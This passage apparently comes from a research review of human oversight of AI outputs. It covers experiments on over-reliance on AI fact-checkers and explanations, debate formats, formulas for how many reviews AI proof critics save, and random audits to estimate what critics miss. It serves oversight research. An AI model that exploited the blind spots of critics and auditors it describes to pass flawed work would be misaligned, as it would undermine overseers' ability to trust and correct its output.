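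Paying people for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on the AI's mistakes, with 67.1% accuracy. Raters with the same bonus who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those mistakes. Every kind of help also slowed people down, especially search results and evidence.

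### What changed with practice

To test the whole procedure, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who were given quoted evidence to help them. A majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. That is 3.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone and 2.0 points higher than the procedure with unaided raters.

The second comparison is less secure than the first because its unaided ratings came from the first round of experiments, while the new round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In a later wave, with more practised raters, single unaided ratings of the full set were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that individual raters scored with evidence in the test of the whole procedure. Practice may therefore explain much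 of the gain that the team attributed to evidence.

Evidence did not significantly improve the practised raters' accuracy. When they saw the checker's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, their accuracy on the hard sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. The whole procedure scored 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output. People could take part in more than one of these experiments, so experience with one display may have affected how they used another.

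A likely reason is that skilled raters have less to gain from a correct verdict, because they would often have reached it anyway, and more to lose from a wrong one. A team that tests a display on new raters would need to retest it once those raters have had some practice.

### Explanations with and without evidence

An earlier experiment also found clear over-reliance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to fool people. The AI was the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

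Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a short explanation that included ChatGPT's verdict, or both. The rest saw the claim with two explanations, one for it and one against it.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
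| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations did much worse than those who saw only the claim. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and speed would miss this and choose explanations. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which deserved more care.

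*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different task, in which people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about conservation research. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. People who saw an AI explanation detected fewer of the wrong answers. Those who saw three relevant paragraphs judged about as accurately as those who had the full article, and worked faster. The test put explanations at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers had told the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

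Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw an AI verdict with a certainty percentage and could open two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation quoted specific parts of the evidence.

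People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation about uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw no explanation. These differences were not significant. 64% of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened either.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways that could affect over-reliance.

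| | Jain and colleagues | Si and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | No AI help | Claim only | Verdict, certainty and evidence |
| Evidence beside the explanation | Yes | In one condition | Yes, in all conditions |
| Decision | Accurate or not | True or false | Use the AI's verdict or do more research |
| AI verdicts that were right | 60.5% | 78% | 50% |

Easy access to evidence can't fully explain Warren and colleagues' more encouraging result. Jain's raters saw quotations next to the reasoning and still over-relied on the assistance. Si's participants were right about 43% of ChatGPT's mistakes when they had both passages and an explanation, compared with 54% when they had passages alone. It also isn't enough for an explanation to refer to its evidence, since the reasoning in Jain's experiment did that too.

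The comparison group probably matters more. All three groups in Warren's experiment saw the verdict, so comparing them can't reveal any harm from the verdict itself. The experiment tested only whether an explanation makes people more likely to accept a wrong verdict they can already see. Measuring over-reliance in the strict sense would require an unaided group. With eight claims and about 70 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

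Warren and colleagues also let participants with a vague doubt choose "do more research", whereas Si's participants had to commit to "true" or "false". Warren and colleagues added this option after a pilot in which people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's output. That suggests evidence can make people depend less on an explanation, at least when two short documents contain most of what they need. Si's participants had ten passages averaging 188 words each.

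A better comparison would keep Warren's evidence and explanations, add a group that sees evidence but no verdict, and ask everyone whether the claim is true. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest reading is that accessible evidence helps people question a verdict but doesn't make the verdict harmless.

### Arguments for both sides

Showing people an argument for each answer could reduce over-reliance, because they don't see a single verdict they can adopt. Jain's debate condition did avoid over-reliance, but it didn't help people when the AI's majority verdict was right. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% people achieved unaided, a difference that was not significant. The team hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the two outputs together were twice as long as any other display. Raters may have ignored them.

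Si's two-sided explanations had a similar effect. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could invent support for a false claim. One such claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers by wins. The explanation in favour repeated "third" as if Wikipedia had confirmed it, while the one against correctly gave his rank as fifth, so a reader without the source had to guess which was right.

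Longer debates have helped more. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people questioned two AI debaters about COVID-19 claims over three rounds, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Three-round debates raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again gave no improvement.

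In both experiments, the single adviser had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. A critic normally argues for the verdict it rates as more likely, so it should be a better adviser. These results therefore show that people can learn from an opposing argument, but not that debate works better than an ordinary critique or a list of quotations.

### How a critic could present its findings

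Of the kinds of help tested in Jain's experiments, reasoning with verdicts was the closest to an ordinary critique, and it misled people most when the AI was wrong. The same effect may explain some of the label changes that annotators made after reading an agent verifier's verdict.

A developer could show the critic's evidence first and its verdict only after the person has recorded a judgment. For the lighthouse claim, the screen would first show "the lamp went electric in 1931" beside the sentence that gives the date as 1937. For CriticGPT's file-opening bug, the evidence would be the path "/safedir_old" and the result of running the code on it. For an agent trajectory, it could be the screenshot that decided the verifier's verdict.

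This extends Jain's result and may not hold. Their checker collected quotations for every sentence, so the presence of evidence didn't suggest an error. If a critic shows evidence only for alleged errors, the presence of evidence reveals its verdict. Its quotations can also be one-sided. Warren and colleagues warn that selective or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive and may be harder for people to spot in longer documents.

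Hiding a critic's findings can also cause people to miss errors. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for mistakes in AI-generated video advertisements. On the same 280 scenes, they marked the product wrong in 58% with AI findings on the screen (by majority verdict) and in 26% without them (averaged over reviewers). Nobody had established the correct answers for the first set of reviews, so the extra marks could be real errors or misplaced trust. But one reviewer who worked without the findings got faster and marked fewer scenes over time, from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20. The same reviewer showed no such decline with the findings.

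Explanations may also be safer when a person can check them without consulting anything else. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026) gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test and AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the share of people who found the correct answer from 27.5% to 47.5%.

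The opposite happened with factual claims, possibly because a logic question contains everything needed to test the explanation, whereas a claim about Joe Torre doesn't. Short proofs and self-contained code are like logic questions in this respect, so a critic's reasons may do less harm there. But the evidence is thin. Each group had only 20 people, and no group worked unaided. In a companion test with visual puzzles, explanations did not improve on the AI's answer alone.

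### Short claims and ordinary raters

The finding that quoted evidence helps more than verdicts with reasons comes from tests on short factual claims. Jain's raters judged one sentence at a time, and Si's and Warren's participants judged single claims. All three teams recruited ordinary people online. Jain and colleagues screened theirs for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, and their practised raters were more experienced people from the same pool, not professional fact-checkers. The finding that it helps to send low-confidence cases to people also comes from tests on single sentences, using one checker whose confidence happened to track its accuracy well.

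Quotations may help less with long reports. A person who reads quotations for each of 50 claims will need far more time than someone who reads a list of alleged errors, and may start to skim. A few quotations may also leave out something important. Irons and colleagues found preliminary signs that explanations caused more over-reliance when the answers were complex, and suggested giving people the full source in such cases.

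Experts might resist a wrong verdict better, or they might trust a critic that is usually right and stop checking. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos without help, then again beside AI scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. This procedure could help distinguish the two outcomes, and could also be used with mathematicians given critiques of proofs or engineers given critiques of agent runs. A second group that repeated the task without AI help would show how much of any change came just from taking another look.

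## What people still have to check

With a critic, a person mostly judges what the critic has selected instead of searching all of the work for errors. An engineer who receives a critic's comments on code decides whether each alleged bug is real. A mathematician with a large batch of AI-written proofs may read only the ones the critic passes.

Judging a critic's flags still takes time. Pisupati and colleagues report that annotators grading critiques of agent runs took about 20 minutes to review the flagged steps in a customer-service run and 30 minutes in a data-analysis run. That is roughly four minutes per critique for customer-service runs, which had about five critiques each, and nine minutes for data-analysis runs, which had about three. At that pace, one pass through all 225 runs takes about 80 hours. They also cite an estimate that a person needs two hours to annotate an agent's run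 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, but that is a different kind of work, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the flags saved.

### How many reviews each sound proof costs

When people read only what a critic passes, their workload depends on how many flawed items get through. Nie and colleagues measure it as the number of reviews for each sound item kept. Let p be the share of items that are sound, c the missed-error rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N items, the critic passes Np(1 − f) sound ones and N(1 − p)c flawed ones. People review all of these, so the number of reviews per sound item kept is

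[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c] / [p(1 − f)] = 1 + (1 − p)c / (p(1 − f)).

The 1 in the formula counts the review of the sound item, and the rest counts the flawed items that people read while looking for it.

Suppose that 5% of proofs are sound and the critic wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. Then (1 − p) / (p(1 − f)) = 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95) = 20, and the formula becomes 1 + 20c. The missed-error rates below come from the Putnam100 benchmark, with gpt-oss-120b as the model. OSVerify is the verifier that searches for errors and then tests each one separately.

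- **No filter:** people read everything, which takes 1 / 0.05 = 20 reviews.
- **Voting:** 1 + 20 × 0.616 ≈ 13 reviews.
- **OSVerify:** 1 + 20 × 0.296 ≈ 7 reviews.
- **OSVerify with its trained validator:** 1 + 20 × 0.104 ≈ 3 reviews.

The load grows quickly as sound proofs become rarer, even if the critic's error rates stay the same.

| Share of proofs that are sound | No filter | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
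|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 65 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 649 | 312 | 110 |

When sound proofs are rare, a critic cuts the unfiltered load by a factor of about (1 − f) / c. This factor is 1.5 for voting, 3.2 for OSVerify and 9.1 with the trained validator. A better proof writer can save as much human work as a better critic. If the share of sound proofs rises from 1% to 5%, the load with OSVerify falls from 32 reviews to 7.

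The figure of three reviews is uncertain because it is based on only about six misses by the trained validator among 58 flawed proofs. The 95% confidence interval for its missed-error rate is about 5% to 21%, or two to five reviews. Harder proofs would require more reviews. At the error rates from the research problems in FirstProof-Eval, people would have to do 14 reviews with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained validator. If thresholds were set on separate Putnam proofs, as an operator would have to do, voting would save no reviews and OSVerify would require about five.

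The formula also leaves out the sound proofs that the critic rejects. With the strict prompt that Mahdavi and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS missed 0.4% of flawed proofs and rejected 74% of sound ones. The load would be only 1.3 reviews, but the rejected sound proofs would never reach a person. Such a critic would exceed Nie and colleagues' limit on false alarms.

Finally, the formula holds only if people recognise a flawed proof when they read one. The expert annotators of the H2V benchmark passed at least five of its 163 flawed solutions, or 3%. Even this low rate matters if most proofs are flawed. Without a filter, people would read 19 flawed proofs for each sound one and accept about 0.6 of them, so more than a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. With the trained validator, they would read two flawed proofs for each sound one and accept about 0.06 of them. The real benefit is probably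 smaller, since flawed proofs that get past a critic may also be harder for people to catch.

### What is left in each kind of work

The next table compares the work that remains for agent runs, proofs and factual answers.

| Work | The critic takes over | People still have to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | Reading the record for failures | Define success | Rosset and colleagues' verifier missed 1% to 8% of failures. In *AGENTHORIZON*, reviewers had unresolved doubts about 327 of 850 supposed successes. |
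| Agent runs | Inspecting files and databases it can open | Establish the true state of the environment in unsettled cases | With stored data, VeriCUA decided 82% of phone runs, up from 45%. It left 18% to 30% of runs undecided across three environments. |
| Proofs | Searching for possible errors | Judge whether alleged errors are real and serious | In tests by Nie and colleagues, OSVerify rejected 58% to 86% of flawed proofs. Sun's system rejected 3 of 11 sound proofs over unstated conventions. |
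| Proofs | Pointing out possible mismatches with a Lean version | Confirm that the formal statement matches the written one | GPT-6 Astra explained two mismatches in minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it where to look. |
| Facts | Finding and quoting relevant pages | Weigh conflicting sources | Quotations raised the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters from 67.3% to 73.3%. ElementCheck reports disputed claims as "not enough information". |
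| Facts | Checking the claims in an answer | Notice omissions | EAVer caught 64% of unsupported claims on one benchmark. A missing fact gives such a checker no claim to test. |
| Facts | Judging claims it is confident about | Judge low-confidence claims | Jain and colleagues' checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, but 60.5% on its least certain sentences, where a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. |

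Somebody has to define success for an agent's task before a critic can judge it, and even a small omission in that definition can change the verdict. Pisupati and colleagues describe a data-analysis task that required average purchase prices but didn't specify rounding. The benchmark marked the agent's answer of 400.75 wrong because the expected answer was 400.7475033663338. A critic can point out the difference, but only the person who wants the figures can decide whether it matters.

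A person who oversees an agent must also be able to act on what the critic finds. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to conclude that overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour, and intervene before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A critic mainly helps users see what the agent is doing, and doesn't give them permission to stop it or a way to restore a deleted file. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to each user.

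People also have to set the standard that the critic applies to proofs. Nie and colleagues note that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in a production system. OSVerify's instructions therefore differ between types of proof, and a person has to write them. If a proof has a Lean version, Lean checks only that version, so someone must still compare it with the claim.

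A checker could save people a lot of time on factual answers. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment took about two and a half minutes per claim when they read passages from Wikipedia. At that pace, one person would need about two hours to check a report with 50 claims. If a checker sent the person only the 15% of claims it was least certain about, as in Jain and colleagues' study, they could judge those seven or eight claims in under 20 minutes. This estimate combines figures from different studies and leaves no time for noticing omissions or catching claims that the checker gets wrong with high confidence.

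### Review capacity in 2026

Mathematicians ran short of reviewing time during 2026. In the first round of First Proof, early in the year, AI systems solved as many as eight of the ten research problems. But they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). Some proofs cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the round had taught them how hard checking correctness can be. The organisers planned to pay anonymous reviewers for the second round, using grants and donations from AI companies. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that the bottleneck had moved from producing ideas to verifying them,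 according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

Submissions have also risen at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

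Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to overload arXiv's volunteer moderators, who dealt with the exceptions individually. On October 1, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, though they might have risen further without the limit. These figures cover every subject on arXiv, and moderators don't referee the papers, so they show pressure on screening rather than on proof checking.

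By the autumn, many AI-written proofs were correct, and mathematicians' complaints had shifted to how hard they were to read. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, predicted that the results in OpenAI's manuscript collection would be true, because people can check the Lean versions, but considered it an open question whether the manuscripts contained proofs that people could read and learn from. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, so even a correct one can be very slow and unpleasant to work through. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a result than for discovering it, so they have little reason to do this work.

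Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They object that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. They also say that AI-conceived ideas need mathematicians who are willing to develop them. Many may not be willing. In mid-November, about a month after OpenAI released a batch of papers and Lean proofs, Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reported that most of the people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read them. This is one mathematician's impression, and no survey supports it.

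A critic can do little about this second shortage. Even if the critic misses no errors, the review formula still gives one review per sound proof. A perfect critic would spare mathematicians the flawed manuscripts, but they would still have to read the hundreds of sound ones to learn from them. The formula also counts every review equally, although a badly written proof may take several times as long to read as a clear one. A critic could help more if it also marked the passages that need a better explanation.

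### Auditing a random sample

People who review only what a critic selects can't measure its errors on everything else. The sound proofs it wrongly rejected are among those it flags, and the errors it missed are in the proofs it passes, so people who read only one group will find only one kind of mistake. The critic could have a serious blind spot even if every review suggests that it works well.

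Pisupati and colleagues accepted this limitation because searching the unflagged runs from scratch would have taken their annotators too long. A quicker remedy is to search a random sample of the work people would otherwise skip.

Suppose that a share q of the agent runs that a critic passes are in fact flawed. The chance that n randomly chosen runs include no flawed ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this chance is at most 5% and the auditors find no flawed runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below q. The required sample is therefore

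n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q),

which is about 3/q when q is small. The table gives the cost of an audit that finds nothing wrong, using two and a half minutes for a short factual claim and two hours for a long coding run.

| Share of flawed items to rule out | Sample | Time for short claims | Time for coding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.2 hours | 58 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 2.5 hours | 118 hours |
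| 1% | 299 | 12.5 hours | 598 hours |

An audit of short claims takes little enough time to repeat every month. For coding runs, one person would need about 15 working weeks to check the 299 runs required to show that fewer than 1% of passed runs are flawed. If one of those runs turned out to be flawed, the number required would rise to 473. Very rare failures are impractical to rule out. To show that fewer than one passed run in 10,000 is flawed, auditors would have to examine about 30,000 runs without finding a failure.

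These numbers hold only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60% of flawed items, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 99 items instead of 59. Auditors who know that the critic passed an item may also check it less carefully. An operator can avoid this by mixing the audited items with flagged ones and hiding the critic's verdicts until the auditors have recorded their own.

Random audits of rejected proofs work poorly if few proofs are sound. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are sound, the trained validator, at its measured error rates, would pass about 146 and reject about 854, including only two or three sound ones. Auditing a tenth of the rejected proofs would add 85 reviews, an increase of nearly 60%. The experts would have less than one chance in four of finding a sound proof, so they would learn almost nothing about the false-alarm rate.

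One test that requires no new reading by experts is to mix proofs already known to be sound into the batch and count how many the critic rejects. If the critic accepts all of 59 such proofs, we can be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 5% of sound proofs like these. The known proofs have to resemble the ones under review, because a critic that accepts polished textbook solutions may still reject a sound proof that a model wrote in an unfamiliar style. The best test proofs are therefore model-written ones that experts have already confirmed.
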